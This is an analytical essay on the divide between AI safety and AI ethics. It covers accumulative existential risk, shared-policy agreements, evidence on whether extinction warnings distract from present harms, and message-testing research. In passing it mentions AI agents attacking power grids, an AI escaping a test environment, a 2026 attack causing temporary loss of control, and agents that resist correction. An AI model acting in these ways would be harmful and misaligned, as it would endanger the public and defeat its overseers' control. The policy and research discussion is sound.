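3. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faster than workers can retrain.
4. Attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once.
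5. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and disinformation hampers attempts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail too.
6. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A sum with invented numbers shows why the early steps matter. Suppose a blackout leads to collapse only if four safeguards all fail: public trust, a stable economy, working hospitals and communications, and cooperation between governments. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is

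0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, the combined risk is 1 in 16. Repairing public trust alone, so that it again fails only 10% of the time, would lower the risk to 1 in 80. In the scenario, the failures also cause one another, so the true risk would be higher than these figures.

On this view, a law against deepfakes could reduce existential risk, and so could a rule that stops AI agents from attacking power grids. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central, international control of advanced AI, somewhat like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. She also recommends that many specialised bodies monitor accumulating harms in different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

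The hardest claim to support is that the collapse would be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that trouble spreads quickly, but it doesn't show that we can't recover. Connections can also help recovery, since regions that still have power can send aid to those that don't. Kasirzadeh describes a plausible mechanism but gives no probability for the scenario and leaves simulations to future work, so the size of the risk is still unknown.

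Her argument also covers only some present harms, since she acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants wrongs them even if society remains stable. Campaigners who relied on accumulative risk would have to rank harms by how much they destabilise society, and discrimination against a small group might come near the bottom. Meredith Whittaker's complaint that some people's suffering counts only once it threatens the privileged would apply to this ranking too.

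The scenario also does little to support a pause in training frontier models, because existing systems could already cause some of the damage. It better supports slower adoption, which would give workers more time to retrain and companies more time to secure their devices.

### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

Two groups can want the same law without sharing a theory of risk. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the term *incompletely theorised agreement* from constitutional law to describe cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. One of their examples is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters had very different ideas about where rights come from.

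Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least in the time available, and both groups want to solve the same urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both conditions, though they acknowledge that others may disagree.

They suggest four areas where the two sides could cooperate: norms for publishing risky research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. For example, two people can support the same restrictions on surveillance for different reasons. One may worry about what companies and governments do with personal data today, while the other may worry that a future government could use AI to impose its values on everyone permanently.

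Stix and Maas cite historical cases as evidence that unity works. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists united in opposing anti-ballistic missile systems helped persuade officials, which prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. In 2003, nanotechnology researchers fell into a bitter public dispute and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to get politicians to deal with the technology responsibly. These cases are suggestive, but a few hand-picked examples can't show how much unity matters. The United States and the Soviet Union also had their own reasons to avoid an expensive arms race.

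The two sides don't have to accept each other's forecasts to support the same law, such as one requiring companies to report serious AI incidents within three days. Supporters of the human-centred agenda want this so that victims and courts can find out what happened, while supporters of limits want governments to hear about near misses like the ones OpenAI overlooked in 2026.

Stix and Maas describe three ways an agreement of this kind can fail. One is that it can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Their own example, publishing norms, has been strained in this way. Both sides can easily agree that researchers should think about misuse before they release a model, but agreement is much harder once someone proposes a ban on publishing models, an idea that worried Richards and colleagues.

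The two sides can also agree too early. If they stop arguing as soon as they find a policy they can both accept, they may never discover one they both prefer.

The worst outcome is an agreement too vague to require anyone to act. If everyone endorses "responsible AI", the disagreement remains but becomes harder to discuss, and no one is safer. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with specified tests.

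People can agree on a concrete law and still disagree about priorities. Those drafting the incident law would have to decide whether a discriminatory rejection counts as serious, and whether an escape from a test environment counts if it hurts nobody. They could include both. But if the regulator received 1,000 reports and had the staff to investigate only 100, the two sides would disagree again about which to investigate first. Both might still be better off with the law, because they would have the reports. Some have already tried such cooperation, for instance in the open letter for restrictions on deepfakes that Bristow and colleagues cite as a model.

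### Objections to the call for unity

In July 2023 Emily Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In the opening of her post, which OODA Loop reproduced, she calls the word ahistorical because it implies that the two were once a whole. She is right about the history. The two agendas have separate origins, so the two groups were never united and cannot "reunite".

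This objection barely affects the idea of agreeing on a law for different reasons, since groups with no common past can do that. Nor does it affect the argument about accumulative risk, since deepfakes can weaken a society whatever the history of the people who study them. It is more of a problem for a broader definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about what the field should include, not what it used to include, but researchers who have studied discrimination for years may not want their work to become a branch of someone else's field.

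Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raises a more radical objection to any such definition, arguing that the term "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. If so, a benefits model and a swarm of agents may have little in common except the name. That is a good reason to write laws about particular systems and uses, but it doesn't rule out a common regulator. Factory inspectors deal with many unrelated machines, and they can still ask who is responsible for each one and how to switch it off.

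Others object that calls for unity hide real disagreements about values, evidence and power. Bristow and colleagues, who favour cooperation, acknowledge all three. They describe the values behind safety research as mainly utilitarian, aiming for the greatest good for the greatest number, including future people. Ethics researchers more often prioritise the worst off or seek greater equality. Suppose a regulator can either end a known injustice to 10,000 poor families or slightly reduce a danger to everyone. The two sides may choose differently even if they agree on the facts.

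This is a serious problem for the broader definition, which judges every project by the harm it prevents and so requires an agreed way of comparing harms. A law that serves both purposes avoids the problem as long as funding lasts.

The main disagreement about evidence is over how likely people are to lose control of AI agents. Bristow and colleagues say that the ethics side generally considers this negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. The July 2026 attack makes it hard to argue that a temporary loss of control is impossible, but it isn't much evidence about a permanent one. This disagreement affects the argument from accumulative risk least, because someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still believe that fakes, botnets and unemployment might cause a society to collapse.

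The disagreement about power is the hardest to overcome. Bristow and colleagues accept that talk of extinction helps AI companies, even when it is sincere. Some critics would cooperate if safety researchers acknowledged this, but others reject any attempt to bridge the divide. Bristow and colleagues believe those who reject it are a minority, but they give no count.

Some of the distrust is personal. Gebru says Google fired her in 2020 after a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, while Google says she resigned. She has little reason to welcome a call for unity from researchers employed or funded by such companies.

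A shared law can answer part of this objection if it binds the companies and an independent body enforces it. But the *Stochastic Parrots* group also wanted the people AI affects to have a say, which they would not have if safety and ethics researchers drafted the law by themselves.

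## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention and resources away from present harms

Warnings of extinction distract from present harms only if those harms get less attention or money than they would have without the warnings. Showing that extinction gets more attention or money than biased hiring tools do is not enough to prove distraction.

Work on present harms can receive a smaller share of funding without losing money to warnings of extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that donors give $100 million a year to work on present harms and $50 million to work on loss of control, and that a few years later they give $120 million and $150 million. The share for present harms has dropped from 67% to 44%, but the people working on them have $20 million more a year to spend. The warnings have drawn money away from this work only if it would otherwise have received more than $120 million.

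People who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms may mean that the public worries less about those harms, that journalists and politicians neglect them, that donors stop funding work on them, or that researchers choose other subjects. There are good experiments on public worry, but the evidence on the other effects is much weaker.

### What the public worries about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

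They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

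Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI, support for regulation, feelings about AI, and concern about other social problems. To test the distraction claim, they asked people to rate how *capable* AI is of causing a harm, how *likely* the harm is within ten years, and how large its *impact* would be. The table gives the average change, in points, among people who had read the headlines about existential risk.

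| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P < 0.005) | – | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (P = 0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.005) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
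| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The P values include a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, but did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1, the headlines made them think it was more capable. Reading about one danger of AI may make people warier of AI in general. In every group of Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

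The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had just read about the end of humanity rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which is about 5% of the scale's range. We might expect this if the distraction claim were true, since a biased hiring tool may seem minor next to extinction. The corrected P value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the difference between 0.049 and 0.051 is unimportant, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result.

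The reason to doubt this is Study 3, in which the same rating rose by 0.11 points. That figure and its uncorrected P value of 0.45 give a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Study 3 was also better designed, because each participant rated every statement, whereas participants in the earlier studies rated only one of each kind. But it included no British participants, who made up half of Study 2's sample, so it was not a complete repeat.

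Hoes called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she had no obvious wish to defend them. Her comment in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read a few headlines and answered straight away, so we don't know what years of such headlines would do. The control group had also lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were often in the news, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure rather than the effect of the whole campaign.

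A more serious limitation is that people can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another. Someone can rate both extinction and deepfakes a 9, but a committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank harms, which forces a choice, but their answer to the distraction claim relies on the ratings. Even a ranking doesn't require participants to give anything up, as legislators and donors must whenever they choose.

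### What politicians and the press pay attention to

Most of the other evidence on attention dates from 2023, when the argument was most intense. It covers the months when extinction first became a mainstream subject, but it isn't evidence about attention in 2026.

Five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention from existing ones, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never become law, so these bills are better evidence of what politicians wanted to be seen doing than of what they achieved.

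The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the distraction claim. Of its four roundtables on risk, three were on subjects close to existential risk and one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were the best place to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That may be true, but heads of government rarely take part in those processes. Even so, the government might not have held a summit without the fear of extinction. The summit took attention from present harms only if it replaced one about those harms, or if it led ministers to do less about them at home.

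Google search data are inconclusive. One comparison covered 14 topics connected with present harms or military AI, including algorithmic bias, Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. People searched for 11 of these more often after existential risk became big news than in the months before, but general excitement about AI could explain that. In a simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, searches for existential risk had no clear effect on searches for ten of the topics. The estimated effect was a moderate rise for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and a fall for "AI ethics" and "copyright", though most people who search for copyright are probably not thinking about AI. The model also assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

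The critics also gained an audience. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, all saw their Twitter followings jump around the time of the warnings. Reporters covering warnings of extinction usually want to quote a sceptic. In autumn 2026, Democracy Now! also interviewed Gebru within weeks of the resignation and the essay that had put extinction back in the headlines.

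But a critic can gain attention without drawing any to the harm she studies. If an interviewer spends forty minutes asking Gebru whether AI will kill everyone, she has forty minutes less to talk about data workers in Kenya. The follower counts don't show whether people are interested in her research or in the quarrel.

Some people compare AI with the environment, where few campaigners complain that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from dirty air, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, doesn't think climate change has been a distraction. He says rich countries began to care about it after they had got their air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about theirs. The comparison is imperfect, because burning coal causes both problems and closing a coal power station helps with both, whereas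 fixing a firm's hiring software does nothing about runaway agents. People who care about smog also mostly believe in climate change, while many people who care about algorithmic bias think extinction by AI is a fantasy.

In 2025, after Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and that he had thought so for more than a year. Hoes and Gilardi had studied individual opinions, but he thought the argument had also failed for coalitions that lobby for policy, because since Biden's order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other while mostly refusing to work together. This is one expert's judgement, but it deserves more weight than most because he gave up a position he had defended in public.

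Some supporters of limits make the reverse complaint. They say that quarrels over bias made the word "safety" unwelcome to Republicans in Washington, so officials stopped listening before anyone could mention loss of control. If that is right, attention to present harms has set back the limits agenda. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction warnings "do not distract" from present harms does not address this complaint, because they studied the opposite effect.

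### Who gets the money

Grants are easier to count than attention. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are among the main American funders of work on present harms, and they gave grants to several organisations both before 2023 and in 2023. The grants cover different numbers of years, so the table shows them as yearly amounts.

| Donor and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
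| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford to the DAIR Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three went up. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement, but foundations take months to decide, so Ford may have chosen them earlier. MacArthur's grant may have come before the warnings. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for similar work. So the warnings did not cause donors to abandon these groups that year, though they could have had a slower effect.

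The headline funding figures show little sign that warnings of extinction draw money away from present harms. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a programme worth $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its subjects as the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, so only part of the money will go to harms such as discrimination. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies". That is a human-centred reason for giving, with no obvious connection to the fear of extinction.

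According to *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog, Humanity AI announced its first grants in May 2026, totalling a little over $18 million. That is less than 4% of the $500 million promised seven months earlier, though this may only mean that the foundations started slowly.

On the other side, Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety research, offered roughly $40 million over five months in February 2025 for technical projects alone. At that rate, this one donor would offer about $96 million a year, close to the average of $100 million a year for the whole Humanity AI coalition. Neither figure is the total for its side, and governments and companies also spend money on both.

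Even a large funding gap would not show that one side had taken money from the other. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, set up the FTX Future Fund in 2022 to fund projects to protect the long-term future. If he had never heard of the danger from AI, he would probably have given more to pandemic prevention, not to the Algorithmic Justice League. The Ford Foundation would also be unlikely to fund research on runaway AI agents.

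Competition is more plausible where one budget covers everything called "responsible AI", as it often does in a company. The most direct allegation of crowding out came from Lazar and Nelson, who complained in 2023 that firms were reportedly investing in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with current harms. But the cuts came during heavy layoffs across the technology industry, and safety teams have not been secure either. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to control superintelligent AI, and one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Spending on products may well be what takes money from both kinds of work in companies.

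### What researchers work on

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities keep apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this separation, starting with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 phrases typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to discard papers on other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

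They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety phrases by its total number of safety and ethics phrases. A paper with only safety phrases scores 1 and counts as pure safety, one with only ethics phrases scores 0 and counts as pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored authors the same way across all their papers. Then they drew a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

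*Homophily* is the share of links in such a network that join people of the same kind. Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1%. For safety authors alone it was 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. These three figures may look inconsistent, since the overall rate is higher than either of the others, but they fit together if out of every 100 links

- 47 join two safety authors,
- 36 join two ethics authors, and
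- 17 join a safety author to an ethics author.

Of every 100 links, 83 stay within a camp, 47 in safety and 36 in ethics. Safety authors are involved in 64 links, 73% of which stay within safety, and ethics authors are involved in 53, 68% of which stay within ethics. Each camp's rate is lower than the overall rate because the 17 links between camps are included in both camps' totals.

We need to know what chance would produce before we can call 83% high. Roytburg and Miller tested this by shuffling the labels and rewiring the links at random, and report that the result would almost never happen by luck (P well below 0.01). They give no expected figure for homophily, but it is easy to estimate. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, 2,236 in all. If they chose partners without regard to camp, the share of links within a camp would be about

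(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² ≈ 0.505, or 50.5%.

If pure safety and pure ethics authors chose collaborators without regard to this difference, about 50 in 100 collaborations would be between the two groups. The actual number is 17, about a third of that.

However, the three percentages fit together so exactly only if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author. Mixed authors are the largest group, making up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51%. So it is misleading to say that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or ethics, because that is true only of collaborations between "pure" authors.

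The 51% also needs caution, because someone with twenty papers on fairness and one that mentions "interpretability", a term on the safety list, counts as mixed. Many of these people may never have thought about extinction. Even so, the count doesn't fit the idea of two separate camps with nobody in between.

Other results in the same paper are weaker than they sound. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors are connected by a chain of five links or fewer. Such chains connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher.

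They also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps. Shuffling the camp labels only lowered the figure to 86.4%. So nearly all of this concentration comes from the network as a whole, in which a few very productive people have connections throughout, and it has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

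None of this shows that safety research has displaced ethics research. The two groups ignored each other, but both grew. Roytburg and Miller found 510 relevant papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024. Their full collection contains 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers, so after several years of growth neither field far outnumbered the other at these conferences. Together with the mixed papers, these make up only about 6% of the 102,329 papers the search began with. Because the rest of machine learning is so much larger than the study of bias, a doctoral student who takes up safety is more likely to have given up some other part of machine learning.

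Research called "AI safety" is often about problems other than extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search that closed on 1 November 2023, and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. Next came a lack of monitoring, which includes systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that resist correction and includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

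The review's search method partly explains this. The search covered papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. It also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review is therefore good evidence that a grant for "AI safety" need not fund work on extinction, but it reveals little about how people who fear extinction spend their time.

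Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry less about distraction than about the effects of equating AI safety with preventing extinction. Researchers who reject the extinction argument may feel that the field has no place for them. The public may not realise that safety also covers ordinary failures. People who find the predictions absurd may oppose safety measures they would otherwise accept. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh does not test whether these effects occur, but the last would hurt both agendas, because a legislator who dismisses "AI safety" as being about extinction might vote against an inspection that would have caught a biased hiring tool.

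In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They describe the divide between the fields as a struggle over scarce resources such as public attention and funding, but they measured the subjects of papers rather than attention or funding. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that have already occurred, while safety researchers wrote more about risks they expect from growing capabilities. Both wrote about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. The two collections are almost the same size because of how the pair gathered them, so their sizes don't show which field is bigger.

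They also note that safety and ethics researchers who share a conference may still talk past each other, and that one field may rediscover ideas the other already has, without citing it or learning from it. This wastes effort on both present and future harms, even if neither field takes researchers from the other.

The best argument that AI safety takes people from AI ethics comes from research on how the safety field recruits. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these have merged overlapping groups into one community with its own values and ways of deciding what is true. Funding, including grants from the FTX Future Fund, helped. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising their study, adds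 that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy.

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethical consequences of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and ends up at a technology company, where she builds language models and reads about their safety in the evenings. She could easily have gone to work on discrimination if a different group had met on campus that week. In recruitment, work on extinction risk and work on present harms might gain at each other's expense, because both draw on the same small pool of technically able people who care about ethics.

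But she is hypothetical, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in depth, so they can't say how many people like her that community has lost. The two fields also don't compete for every job. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. That may have made their work worse, but it also means they took fewer university posts that might have gone to someone studying fairness.

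### How to test the claim properly

A better test would have people divide a limited budget. Several foundations could run 60 grant panels with real money, giving each panel the same 50 proposals and enough to fund ten. The proposals would cover loss of control, present harms from AI, and subjects such as malaria or housing. Before choosing, 20 panels picked at random would hear a briefing on extinction, 20 would hear one on discrimination and deepfakes, and 20 would hear one on an unrelated subject. The researchers would publish in advance how large a drop in funding for present harms would count as distraction.

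If the panels that heard about extinction paid for more work on loss of control, they would have less money for other proposals. The list of proposals they rejected would show whether the money came from work on hiring tools or from work on housing.

Legislators are harder to study. A similar experiment could offer briefings to American state legislatures and record for a full session which bills their members sponsor, what they ask about at hearings, and how their staff spend their time. Members of a chamber talk to each other, so the researchers would have to assign briefings by chamber rather than by member. The states have only 99 chambers, which is enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

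No experiment of this kind can reproduce years of headlines. To study slow effects, researchers would have to look for sudden changes that had nothing to do with present harms. One such change was the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which removed a large source of money for the safety community within days. If safety work had been drawing people and grants away from ethics work, ethics organisations should then have found it easier to hire and raise funds. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and interest in every kind of AI risk rose sharply, which makes the effect of the collapse hard to isolate.

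Researchers could partly address this by comparing organisations that had been competing for staff with FTX's grantees to similar organisations that had not, since ChatGPT affected both. They should also run the grant panels in two versions, one where panels could take money from any subject and one where they would have a fixed budget for AI alone, as a company's responsible-AI team does. If work on present harms lost money only in the second version, separate budgets would fix the problem without anyone having to stop warning about extinction.

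## Which framing persuades the public and legislators

A warning about extinction can fail to win support for any law, even if it doesn't reduce people's concern about deepfakes. Campaigners who want tighter control of AI disagree about which warnings do win support. Some hold that only the prospect of catastrophe justifies strong limits. They argue that a government can respond to lost jobs by paying for retraining, and perhaps to chatbots that harm teenagers by requiring age checks, so neither harm is much of a reason to stop anyone training a frontier model. Others hold that people act on harms they can see, such as lost jobs or hurt children, and that politicians won't regulate AI companies until enough voters are angry about those harms.

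Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the second case in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They consider extinction a real danger but think warning about it is a poor way to recruit people. They argue that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They add that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported Adam Raine's suicide.

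### Worry, priority and policy

Surveys can measure how worried people are, how high they rank an issue, or which policies they support. Someone may be very worried about AI and support almost any regulation proposed in a poll, but still rank AI well below the cost of rent.

Public worry about AI is high. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. It is unclear whether worry about loss of control is changing. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it has held steady at around 60%, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to the field, cites Seismic figures showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. These figures probably come from differently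 worded questions, and neither trend is safe to rely on.

However, people in the five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

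Support for regulation is broad. The essay reports an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But the question combined AI safety with data security, and some of the 80% may have been thinking mainly about data security.

No poll seems to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the warnings of September 2026. The nearest evidence is two polls from different countries. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 52% of British adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 people in June, up from 48% in October 2023. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll at the American elections in November said AI would do society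 more harm than good. The difference between the two polls doesn't show how the warnings affected opinion.

### Tests of messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, stops people from rating everything highly. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk also ranked last or second-last in most groups, but it was fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

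A forced ranking measures which message people prefer, not whether any of them changes minds. There was no control group, and even the lowest-ranked message might still persuade somebody. Wording also affected the results, as one badly received line about AI as a therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental-health theme. In related focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often assumed it was up to them to retrain.

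A British trial had a stronger design. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. It had registered its plans in advance. According to the founder's essay, environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the best performer at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved 14% of readers. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and the gap in signatures between messages may be much smaller than the gap in scores. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's request for funding for message experiments, lists the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting will fail outside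 it.

The extinction framing came last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods. Their results agree less about which framings work. The American test did not include the environment, and the British test did not include children and AI companions, although 69% of parents in the Seismic survey worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

Jobs may be a weaker theme than the American ranking suggests. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang. Three groups were each given a different date by which experts expected AI to threaten jobs (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth was given no date. People told the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away, so making a harm feel close may not be enough to persuade people.

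Evidence is mixed on whether campaigns should focus on corporate power. *UK Compass*, a survey of British voters, found that "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only frame it tested that appealed both to Green voters on the left and to Reform voters on the populist right. Even most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), based on research with 8,255 people, advises American advocates to move away from stories centred on corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The British survey was designed to find a position that could hold a coalition together, while the American research aimed to improve public understanding of the subject. Anger at billionaires might unite a coalition without improving that understanding.

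The way a story is told may matter as much as its subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several stories was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented, while the others came from news reports. In the American ranking, too, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction. So people will listen to warnings of catastrophe, at least when they can picture what happens and to whom.

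The research firm Engagious found something similar in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), does not name a client. In late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and a danger they might have dismissed as science fiction now seemed plausible.

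Focus groups are too small to show how many voters a message would move, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. But its finding fits Trippenbach and colleagues' theory. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The American ranking and the British trial both took place before July 2026, at a time when people warning of runaway AI had no comparable event to cite. If someone repeated both studies today, extinction might still come last, but loss of control could do better.

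### Which rules people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured policy preferences with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might put innovation first, leave enforcement to the government and apply in one country, while the other puts safety first, lets companies regulate themselves and applies internationally. Over thousands of choices, each feature appears with every combination of the others, so researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices by itself.

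The two political scientists surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, through the survey company Dynata. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks of each use. Putting safety before innovation raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. Choosing government over company control made about a quarter as much difference, as did choosing international over national rules.

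The preference for safety was equally strong in all three areas, so it doesn't depend on people thinking about war. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. These results are discouraging for a plan that needs a treaty between the two countries.

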